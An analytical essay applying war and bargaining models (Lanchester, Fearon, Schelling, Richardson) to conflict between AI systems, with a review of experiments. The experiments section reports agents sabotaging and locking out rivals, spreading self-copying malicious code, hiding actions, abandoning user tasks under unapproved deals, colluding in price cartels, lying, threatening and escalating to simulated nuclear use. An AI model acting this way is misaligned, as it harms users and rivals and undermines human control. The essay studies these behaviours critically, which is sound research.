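Fights between AI systems could follow either law. The linear law would fit better if a thousand agents could reach a rival's network only through a gateway that handles a few connections at a time, since most of them would be waiting, as in the narrow pass. It would also fit better if they had to search at random for hidden machines, which resembles shelling an area. The square law would fit better where each side can locate and reach all the other's machines. A small but very capable faction would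 therefore try to stay hidden behind a few gateways, while a large one would try to expose its rival's machines to attack. MacKay adds that even in the open, a small, superior force facing a huge one may at first fight a roughly linear battle, because most of its enemies cannot get into position to attack.

### When beaten machines change sides

Both laws treat a beaten unit as gone. A server that loses a fight may instead start working for the winner, which is capture: taking control of an agent or its hardware without its agreement, not winning it over by persuasion. The model below is only an illustration. It keeps Lanchester's rates but hands every beaten machine to the side that beat it:

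dA/dt = αA − βB

dB/dt = βB − αA

The total number of machines stays the same. Suppose α = β = 0.1 per hour, so each machine beats one opponent every ten hours on average. Suppose also that A starts with 520 machines and B with 480.

| Hours | A and B if beaten machines are lost | A and B if they change sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 and 480 | 520 and 480 |
| 4 | 365 and 305 | 545 and 455 |
| 8 | 269 and 180 | 599 and 401 |
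| 12 | 217 and 84 | 720 and 280 |
| 16.1 | 200 and 0 | 1,000 and 0 |

If beaten machines change sides, A's lead doubles about every three and a half hours, and an almost even split becomes total victory in about 16 hours. If they are destroyed instead, the fight takes exactly as long but leaves the winner with only 200 machines. If half change sides and half are lost, the winner ends with about 447.

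Capture also changes who wins. A gains machines whenever αA is greater than βB. Numbers aren't squared here as they are in the square law, so speed matters as much as numbers. Suppose A has 210 machines that work four times as fast as B's 790. Under the square law B wins and keeps about 669 machines, but with capture A ends up with all of B's machines.

Capture also makes luck matter more. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) criticises the standard equations for ignoring random fluctuations, which can decide a battle between nearly equal sides. If losses in the 520 to 480 example happen at random, at the same average rate, the smaller side wins less than 2% of the time when machines are only destroyed. With capture it wins about 10% of the time, because early luck strengthens it as well as weakening the enemy.

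Capture could also make both sides more willing to fight, because it shrinks the bargaining range. In the example, fighting destroys 800 of the 1,000 machines without capture and none with it, so most of the losses that make peace attractive would disappear.

Researchers have published similar models. Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, combined Lanchester's equations with a model of epidemics to study a force that is under fire while malware spreads through it. Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress (2011), in *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts*, modelled civil wars in which any region that one side loses goes to the other. Each side fights better where the local people support it. If loyalties never change, the starting sizes of the two forces do not affect the result, and a stalemate is possible. For example, if each side has half the population's support and is twice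 as effective among its own supporters, each ends up holding two thirds of the regions that support it and one third of the regions that support the other side. If people instead drift towards whichever side is winning, total victory for one side is the only stable result. Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data to test this.

Whether captured machines behave more like loyal or opportunistic regions probably depends on their design. Hardware that runs only software approved by its owner would be of little use to a captor, and a defender could wipe its machines before losing them. Either measure would make capturing a machine more like destroying it.

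### How well the laws fit real battles

According to Stymfal (2022), the square law became the default for large modern battles after a 1954 study matched it to the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports that in Stymfal's own analysis of Iwo Jima, the square law had an R² of 0.99, meaning that it accounted for 99% of the variation in the data. The linear law had an R² of 0.90, and a "log law", in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, had 0.94. Because three such different laws all fit well, the battle is weak evidence for which is right. The daily records also cover only the American troops.

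The laws do worse on battles with daily figures for both sides. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, review the tests on the Battle of Kursk, fought between German and Soviet forces in 1943. In one test, the linear law had an R² of 0.62, the log law 0.54 and the square law 0.29. Splitting the battle into four phases raised all three to about 0.8, but predicting the average losses for each phase scored about the same, so the equations added nothing. Pincombe and colleagues also found that, on most days, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired had no connection with how many of their soldiers were fighting, a connection Lanchester's equations require.

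*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither the linear nor the square law fits the Ardennes fighting of 1944 and 1945. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on historical ground combat, none of which established the square law, and concludes that no test ever has. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Iwo Jima study, unless one discounts that study for the reasons above. MacKay is more forgiving, since he thinks that the constant, blind slaughter the equations describe rarely leaves good records, and that the well-recorded battles were really many small engagements. He still concludes that such models are little use for predicting a particular battle.

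The same goes for AI systems. The equations can help show why concentration matters or when speed can make up for numbers, but "600 survivors" is not a forecast. Identical machines that feel no fear might fit the assumptions better than soldiers in some ways, but they would fit them worse in others. Lanchester's equations describe steady losses, while one flaw in shared software could disable every machine running it at the same moment. The basic equations also don't account for a side repairing the flaw during the fighting, restarting lost instances from backups, surrendering, or having its power switched off by its owner. And because they begin with both sides already fighting, they leave out any advantage in striking first.

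### Striking first

Suppose A and B each have 500 equally good machines, and A attacks for one hour before B responds. In the capture model, A then has 553 machines to B's 447 and goes on to capture the rest. B would have won if it had had the same head start.

Fearon worked out when an advantage of this kind rules out peace. Let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and ps its chance if B does. A will keep to a peaceful division only if its share x is greater than pf − cA, where cA and cB are again the costs of fighting. B will keep to it only if x is less than ps + cB. A share that satisfies both exists only if

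pf − ps < cA + cB.

Peace is stable only if the first-strike advantage is smaller than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Suppose A would win 70 percent of the time if it struck first and 30 percent if B did, and each side would lose 0.15 of the prize's value by fighting, whoever won. The advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which exceeds the combined losses of 0.30. A would refrain from attacking only if it got more than 0.55 of the prize, and B only if A got less than 0.45, so no division satisfies both. If the chances were 60 and 40 percent, the advantage would fall to 0.2, and any share for A between 0.45 and 0.55 would keep the peace. In the example with 500 machines each, pf is close to 1 and ps close to 0, so peace would be stable only if the combined losses were about as large as the whole prize.

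Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly does not help them, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate later. He also shows that other kinds of offensive advantage are less dangerous. If the advantage is only that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the range of deals narrows, but this problem does not arise. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, a side that cares most about survival may become more cautious.

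Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems worse. His argument from 1914 may be less reassuring for AI systems, because their first-strike advantages could be new and brief. An agent could discover a flaw in a rival's software overnight, and the rival could repair it a week later.

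Each side's fear of a first strike can also increase the other's. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who has one too. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling had asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether this kind of fear could lead two rational parties into war.

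His basic answer was that they could not. Give peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack a value of h, being surprised −h, and a simultaneous attack 0. Let P be the chance that the other side will attack whatever happens, through madness, error or a real preference for war. Waiting is worth (1 − P) − Ph, and attacking is worth (1 − P)h, so waiting is better as long as

P < 1 − h.

If h is 0.5, a 20 percent chance of attack makes waiting worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both sides hold back. At 80 percent, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The outcome depends only on whether the original danger is enough to justify an attack, and thinking about what the other side thinks doesn't change it.

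The answer changes once each side relies on an imperfect warning system. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer real attacks but gives more false alarms, which can set off a mistaken counterattack. When A makes its alarm more sensitive, A becomes more dangerous to B, so B has a reason to do the same, which makes B more dangerous to A. Depending on how good the systems are, this cycle may level off or keep escalating. Automated cyber defences seem especially prone to it. They face constant probing, much of it harmless, and if they are allowed to strike back they may have to guess who was responsible. Schelling credits Arthur Lee Burns, a researcher in Australia, with the further worry that a third party could stage an attack to start a war between the other two.

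A side can benefit from some surprising remedies, such as improving its rival's warning system at its own expense, or weakening its own ability to attack by surprise in a way the rival can see. An agreement to make the alarms less sensitive would be harder to check, because the important part is the rule for responding to an alarm, which nobody can see from outside.

### Must rival AI systems fight until one is left?

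Some writers expect conflict between advanced AI systems to end with a single survivor. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls war between AGIs "a near certainty" and thinks people might not notice it. One day an advanced system would simply stop working, and its developers would put it down to a technical fault. The argument rests on four premises, not all of which the essay spells out:

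1. The systems' goals are totally incompatible, so neither can accept the other keeping anything.
2. Attack beats defence, so a surprise strike can remove a rival completely.
3. Nothing deters the attacker, because the victim cannot hit back and nobody else knows who did it.
4. A surviving rival has nothing to offer that the attacker could not provide for itself.

If all four hold, each system should strike as soon as it expects to win, and the winner should then turn on the next rival.

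Divergent goals can be partly compatible. Two evenly matched systems that each want a whole cluster would normally both do better by splitting it than by fighting. A system would prefer to fight only if it valued half the cluster at much less than half as much as the whole. For example, if the value were the square of the system's share, half the cluster would be worth 0.25, but an even fight would be worth 0.4 on average, after subtracting 0.1 for losses from the fighting. Some goals may be like this, such as sole control of a successor model, but most uses of computing power are not.

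Whether attack beats defence is harder to judge. A. Nobody concedes that a capable system would keep backups and spread its copies widely, but argues that an attacker would wait until it could reach all of them. Even with a 99 percent chance of finding each of a rival's 100 hidden copies, independently of the others, the attacker would have only a 37 percent chance of finding them all. A single flaw that exposed every copy would greatly improve those odds. A. Nobody also argues that a winner could keep the remnants down while it grew stronger, which is plausible, since a hidden copy without computing power can do very little. But a system that has to wait for certainty is not under pressure to strike early, and its rivals may find it first.

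*AI and the Probability of Conflict* cites Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, two AI governance researchers, who note that experts before the First World War wrongly expected attackers to have the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that new weapons such as drone swarms and cyberattacks help the attacker at first, but that defenders find and close their gaps as both sides build up. If so, the most dangerous time is soon after a new capability appears.

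Deterrence depends on what survives a first strike. Schelling observed that a country needs enough nuclear missiles left after an attack to punish the attacker, so limiting the number on each side can make a surprise attack more tempting. An AI faction with several independent data centres could threaten to retaliate, but one with a single data centre could not, even if it had a thousand backup files. The victim must also know who attacked it. If AI attacks were as hard to trace as A. Nobody expects, deterrence would be weak even between well-defended rivals. In *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, attacks are also hard to trace, but the result is different. AGIs working for states of similar strength would wear each other down through many small acts of sabotage just below the level of detection. This would do a lot of damage but need not eliminate any side.

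A gain from trade makes peace easier to keep. Suppose cooperation adds g to the value of the cluster. The two sides would lose that gain too if they fought, so Fearon's condition becomes pf − ps < cA + cB + g. In the example where an advantage of 0.4 outweighed costs of 0.30, any gain above 0.1 would restore a peaceful division. It is less clear how much two AI systems would gain from trade. Countries trade partly because their land and people differ, but an AI that captured a rival's model might be able to copy skills it would otherwise have to trade for. Trade is more likely to matter where each side controls factories, data or human customers that would not survive a takeover.

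A. Nobody replies that if even one hostile system, a "hunter-killer", might exist, every other system must attack first, however much it would like to cooperate. Schelling's condition shows when that follows. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, a system should wait unless it thinks its rival is more likely than not to attack. If surprise is worth 95 percent as much as peace, a 5 percent chance that the rival will attack is enough to justify striking first. The reply therefore works only when a system would lose almost nothing by destroying a peaceful rival. It also leaves open which system to attack. Destroying a peaceful neighbour would not remove the hunter-killer, and it would give the other systems good reason to think the attacker was the hunter-killer.

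## What current AI models do when their goals clash

Theory can show when two AI systems would gain by fighting, but not how current models behave. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by having models share a computer, lead rival states through a simulated nuclear crisis, or run competing businesses.

### Three agents and one program

In the most direct test, run in August 2026, Anthropic gave three instances of one model incompatible tasks. Each instance worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and could reach a fourth machine, which held an application's server software. Anthropic told each instance to move that software from Python to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and did not mention the other two instances. The instances had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

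With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another more and more aggressively while guarding their own work. They stopped their rivals' programs, blocked their rivals' accounts and spread malicious code that copied itself. Some also disguised their actions.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | What it means |
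|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to carry on |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way out, by standing down or by some other means |
| Not settled | The agents were still in conflict when time ran out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98 percent). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. According to the software site Hyrax, 61 percent of Sonnet 4.6's episodes and 60 percent of Opus 4.6's ended by force. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left dozens of episodes unresolved after four hours.

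In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They left notes in the shared project explaining the mix-up, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Some apologised. An Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly."

The truce figure doesn't cover what happened earlier in an episode. Nearly all of Mythos 5's fights ended well, but Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents often locked the other agents out first, and in some episodes they then restored access and agreed to a truce. One Mythos Preview agent called a lockout "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless struggle that would leave the software unusable.

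In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a contest. They agreed to compare the software's performance in each language and let the winner keep the project. The agent working in Rust, which is known for its speed, expected to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others while favouring Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their tasks.

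The agents could not divide the contest's prize, and the losers kept their word even though no one was there to enforce it. Their users might have been less pleased, because two of the three agents followed a deal that no person had approved and abandoned what a person had asked them to do. Anthropic sees a tension here, because the independence that lets agents settle a dispute also weakens human control over them.

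### What the turf war shows

Mistaken beliefs seem to have driven the escalation. No agent knew what instructions the others had, and each assumed the others were hostile. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do. That is plausible, since agents that worked out the others' goals tended to stop. A stronger test would be to tell the agents about one another at the start and see how much of the sabotage disappears.

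The conditions were unusually good for making peace. All three agents were copies of one model, so an agent inclined to offer a truce faced two others with the same inclination. A Mythos 5 agent facing two Sonnet 4.6 agents might do much worse. The agents' goals also came from instructions, which an agent can recognise as somebody's mistake and raise with a human. An agent that had picked up its goal in training would have nobody to raise it with, and rival companies' agents would have no shared boss. The agents turned to sabotage readily even under these favourable conditions, which is worrying.

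Similarity among agents also has drawbacks. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which ruined their scores. In another experiment, which involved conflict only in a broad sense, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million and accepted only 117.

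### Models as leaders of rival states

The best-known experiments on AI and escalation involve simulated wars. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models as military and diplomatic decision-makers in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but later work has followed the study's pattern.

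Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

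On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They picked from 30 actions that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The game ranked these on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

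At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic attack, meaning one on major cities. Three games ended in full-scale nuclear war. The models differed a good deal:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
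| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached strategic threats | 64% of games | 36% | 29% |
| Reached full-scale nuclear war | 0% of games | 14% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, its highest action in a typical game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175 on the scale). With a deadline, its typical peak was 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. In one game it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes just before the deadline, when Gemini had predicted a conventional attack.

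Claude Sonnet 4 was more calculating. Its low-level actions matched its announcements, or came close, 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the scale, where nuclear options begin, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents could see this record but failed to adjust.

Threats rarely made the other side back down. After a nuclear-level action, which could be as mild as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the opponent de-escalated 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times.

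Copies of the same model did not reliably keep the peace either. A game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached nuclear use on turn 4 and was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

### Did the models or the games cause the escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded aggression. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Both sides lost forces in nuclear fighting, but the destruction did not otherwise affect who won, so a side could win by launching a full-scale nuclear attack. Payne also wanted to separate threats from use, so a threat to destroy cities gained much less territory unless somebody had already used a nuclear weapon. This rule made using one more rewarding.

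He also made territory zero-sum, so no agreement could have left both sides better off. His games therefore test how far models will go to win, but provide little evidence about whether they would miss a deal that benefited both. The lack of concessions is also less surprising, because conceding helped only the opponent.

Some of the escalation came from chance. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that there were 46 of these accidents and that they could only escalate the conflict. They produced two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and the game ended before it could explain or make amends. Payne reports this, but his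 totals still include the accidents. Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war, and it did so once.

The effect of deadlines is also unclear, because the games with deadlines had harsher stories. In one, each side read in its instructions that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, defeat meant the end of the government, and the instructions included the phrase "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, so GPT-5.2 may have responded to the stakes as much as to the deadline.

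A different criticism is that the models were repeating what people have written about war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the texts available for training contain much more about threats, deterrence and resolve than about how to end a nuclear war early or live with a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials tend to voice their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders decide.

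Payne anticipated part of this objection. Every model received the same Cold War profiles and played both sides, yet they behaved very differently. If the setting had simply triggered old patterns, he argues, they should have behaved alike, and probably with more caution, since the real Cold War crises ended without nuclear use. This is a good answer to the claim that the setting dictated each move, but it does not explain why all three models were so aggressive, which could still come from texts or rules they had in common.

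League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found much less aggression in a game with different rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

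League and Dawson suspect that the objective matters more than the model's character. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in how players moved and in who set the goals, so they cannot say which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying each factor separately. Those runs would be cheap, and the 95 percent figure deserves little weight until someone has done them.

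They also saw clear recitation in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game. A real conflict between AI factions would have no historical precedent for models to recite. They might reason about the situation or fall back on the closest human war in their training data, and we can't tell from these games which they would do.

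### Vending machines, threats and cartels

Business simulations are less dramatic, but their agents can gain by trading, so some deals benefit both sides. In Vending-Bench Arena, run by the company Andon Labs, AI agents, usually four, each operate a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in fees. They set prices, buy stock, email one another, and can send each other money or goods. Andon Labs scores each agent on its own profit. The instructions to the agents neither encourage nor forbid dishonesty.

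Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, analysed 2,583 emails that 13 models sent one another in 20 of these simulated years. They classed 12.6 percent as misaligned, meaning that the email contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Such emails appeared in every run. A language model classified the emails, software checked factual claims against the simulation's records, and judges from two other developers' model families gave similar results. Most of the misaligned behaviour was lying rather than open conflict, with false claims the most common problem.

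The odds of a misaligned reply were 1.65 times as high when a model had received a misaligned email, and 1.58 times as high when it was running low on stock. Starting from a 12.6 percent chance, either increase would bring it to roughly 19 percent. Li and colleagues stress that these are associations and may not be causes, but they fit a familiar pattern of responding to hostility in kind and becoming less scrupulous during shortages.

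Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in these tests. In May 2026, Andon Labs wrote in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that the Claude models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all created cartels, lied about paying refunds and used control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often.

A change in training may explain the improvement. According to the commentary *Anthropic Deleted Something From Opus 4.8. That Deletion Is the Whole Story*, Anthropic found that training meant to make Opus 4.7 better at business and harder for hostile agents to exploit had accidentally made it dishonest. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model is markedly more honest when it works as an agent, but somewhat less resistant to attacks such as instructions hidden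 in the material it reads. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a LessWrong review of that document, suggests that the deletion probably caused both changes. If so, developers face a trade-off between honesty and resistance to attack, because practice against dishonest opponents can teach a model to be dishonest too.

The improvement didn't last:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Conduct towards rivals |
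|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models |
| Fable 5 | June | Started price collusion and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies |
| Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time |

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports the June results, and also that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the July and September results. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers, for example by making up prices that it said another firm had charged.

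Collusion can turn into conflict when a cartel breaks down, as one did within days in the July round. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it sent Sol an angry email. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified. Management acknowledged reports but never intervened.

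This was a small-scale commitment problem, and Opus 5 learned to play the same way. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and included threats in its business emails. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

### What raised aggression and what lowered it

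These experiments used different models and measured different things, but a few patterns recur. One is that agents were more aggressive when their goal required someone else to lose. League and Dawson's players turned to nuclear weapons only once one side had such a goal, and Payne's scoring gave both sides such a goal. In Anthropic's experiment, the agents' goals were incompatible from the start, though no agent knew it.

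A known final round also seems to worsen conflict, as it did in Chupilkin's experiment. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive in Payne's games with deadlines, though the deadline in those games was also a last chance to avoid defeat.

Communication can clear up misunderstandings, and it helped when a deal was possible, but it does not remove the reward for cheating. Non-binding messages made war less common in Chupilkin's games, and explaining their instructions helped Anthropic's agents make peace. Communication did not keep the peace between Payne's models, even though their actions matched their announcements about 70 percent of the time. The vending agents in the July cartel agreed on a minimum price by email and then broke the agreement.

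Nobody has yet run a clean test of how an outside authority affects these conflicts. Some of Anthropic's agents asked for a human to settle the dispute, and Sol appealed to a management that never acted. An Arena round could test whether agents keep agreements when management investigates complaints and fines agents that break them.

In recent incidents outside these simulations, agents have worked together as well as clashed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes, among other cases, Mythos 5 instances that coordinated across separate test runs.

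### Do more capable models fight less?

In Anthropic's experiment, Mythos 5 made peace far more often than the older models, which seems to suggest that more capable models are better at resolving conflicts. Anthropic concludes more cautiously that the ability to resolve conflicts did not simply rise with other abilities, and that the Mythos models could take forceful action faster. Mythos 5 may also have had training that favoured cooperation, in which case general ability would explain less of its peacemaking.

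Li and colleagues found no link between how well a model performs in the single-player version of Vending-Bench and how often it sends misaligned emails. They also did not find that stronger models took particular advantage of weaker ones. Conduct likewise varied without a steady trend across successive Claude models, improving with Opus 4.8, getting worse with Fable 5 and Opus 5, and improving again with Opus 5.5.

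According to their shared system card (Anthropic, 2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. So the same model reached a truce in 98 percent of its turf wars and formed cartels in three quarters of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Both results may reflect the same skill at working out what rivals want and proposing terms they will accept, which an agent can use to end a pointless fight or to overcharge customers.

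Greater ability probably helps when agents fight by mistake, because a more capable agent is more likely to notice the mistake. We have much less reason to expect it to help when agents gain from fighting or cheating. In those cases, what a developer rewards in training may matter more, and good conduct does not have to lead to poor results. In the single-player version of Vending-Bench, Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, but GPT-6 Astra earned more than either, and Andon Labs never caught Astra lying.

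## How fast a conflict could escalate, and where humans fit in

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, each side made one move per turn, however long it took to think, but real opponents do not wait for each other. A dispute between AI agents could run through hundreds of moves before a person has read the first alert. A war between robot armies might still take years, so faster moves need not mean a shorter conflict.

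### Three kinds of speed

A decision cycle is the time a party needs to observe, decide and act once. A trading program can complete one in milliseconds, while a government may need days. Language-model agents usually take seconds or minutes per action. Parties with shorter cycles can fit more exchanges into an hour.

The speed of escalation also depends on how many agents act at once. A thousand agents that each need a minute per move make a thousand moves a minute between them. The number of agents can also determine whether a conflict spreads at all. Suppose every hostile act has a 5 percent chance of provoking each agent that sees it into a hostile act of its own. If 10 agents see each act, it provokes an average of 0.5 further acts, and the conflict dies out after about two acts in total. If 40 agents see each act, it provokes an average of two, and the number of new hostile acts doubles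 every round, even though the agents are no quicker or more aggressive. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) describes a threshold of this kind for AI agents whose actions set off further actions.

Agents built on the same model make this worse, because they tend to do the same thing at the same moment. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a shared software project, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name.

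The last kind of speed is how fast the means to fight can grow. A faction that takes over servers may double in size within hours, but new chips and power stations take years to build. Without such growth, the factions in a very fast exchange soon run out of resources to fight with.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let x and y be the levels of arms, or of hostile activity, on two sides:

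dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The numbers a and b measure how strongly each side responds to the other, while m and n measure restraint, or how much the expense or exhaustion from a side's own level of arms holds it back. Richardson called g and h grievances, meaning hostility that would exist even if the other side had no arms.

The contest is stable when

mn > ab.

If mn is larger than ab, both sides settle at a steady level. If ab is larger, both levels grow without limit. Suppose a and b are 0.5 per hour and m, n, g and h are all 1. Then mn is 1 and ab is 0.25, and both sides settle at a level of 2. If a and b rise to 0.95, both sides still settle, but at 20. If they rise to 1.2, ab becomes 1.44, and the levels eventually grow by about a fifth every hour.

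Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. For example, suppose three AI factions each have a restraint of 1 and respond to each rival with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them alone would settle down, because each faction's restraint is greater than its response to the other. With all three present, each faction responds to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which is more than its restraint, so the arms race escalates without limit.

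The historical support for these equations is weak. Richardson saw the rapid growth in military spending from 1908 to 1914 as evidence for them, but each country's spending could have grown that way for domestic reasons. Smith reports that most reviews find limited evidence of a stable relationship between rivals' spending. India and Pakistan seemed to have such a relationship from 1962, but it broke down around 1997, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They may therefore fit automated systems with fixed rules better than they fit governments, though nobody has tested them on AI factions.

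### When speed changes the outcome

If both sides become 60 times as fast, every number in the equations becomes 60 times as large. Both mn and ab then grow 3,600-fold, so whichever was larger stays larger. What used to take an hour takes a minute, but a stable contest stays stable and settles at the same level as before. Its stability and final level also stay the same if only one side speeds up, provided that side's restraint speeds up as much as its responses.

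The danger comes when retaliation speeds up more than restraint. Suppose one faction in the stable example automates its counterattacks, raising a from 0.5 to 5 per hour, while a person still decides when the fighting has become too damaging to continue, so m stays at 1. Then ab rises to 2.5 while mn is still 1, and the contest becomes unstable even though the other side has changed nothing. This is an easy mistake to make, because a rule for hitting back is easier to write than a rule for when to give up.

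Delay can also upset a stable contest. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, let both sides act on information that is out of date by a time τ. When the two sides are alike, the condition they derive simplifies to

τ < π / (2(a + m)).

In the stable example, information can be up to π/3 hours old, or about 63 minutes. If it is older, each side keeps correcting for a situation that has already changed, and the gap between them swings back and forth, wider each time. If both sides react 60 times as fast, the limit falls to 63 seconds, and a five-minute-old report that was harmless before could destabilize the peace. The outcome stays the same only if information also arrives 60 times as fast. Faria and Martynyuk corrected an earlier result that had put the safe delay three times too high.

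This result depends on the model's assumption that each side's restraint is delayed, as well as its responses to the rival. If each side always knew its own level of activity and could hold itself back at once, a delay in seeing the rival, however long, would not make a contest unstable as long as mn was greater than ab. An agent that accurately tracks the damage it causes is therefore safer, even when it sees its opponent poorly.

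### What happens before a human steps in

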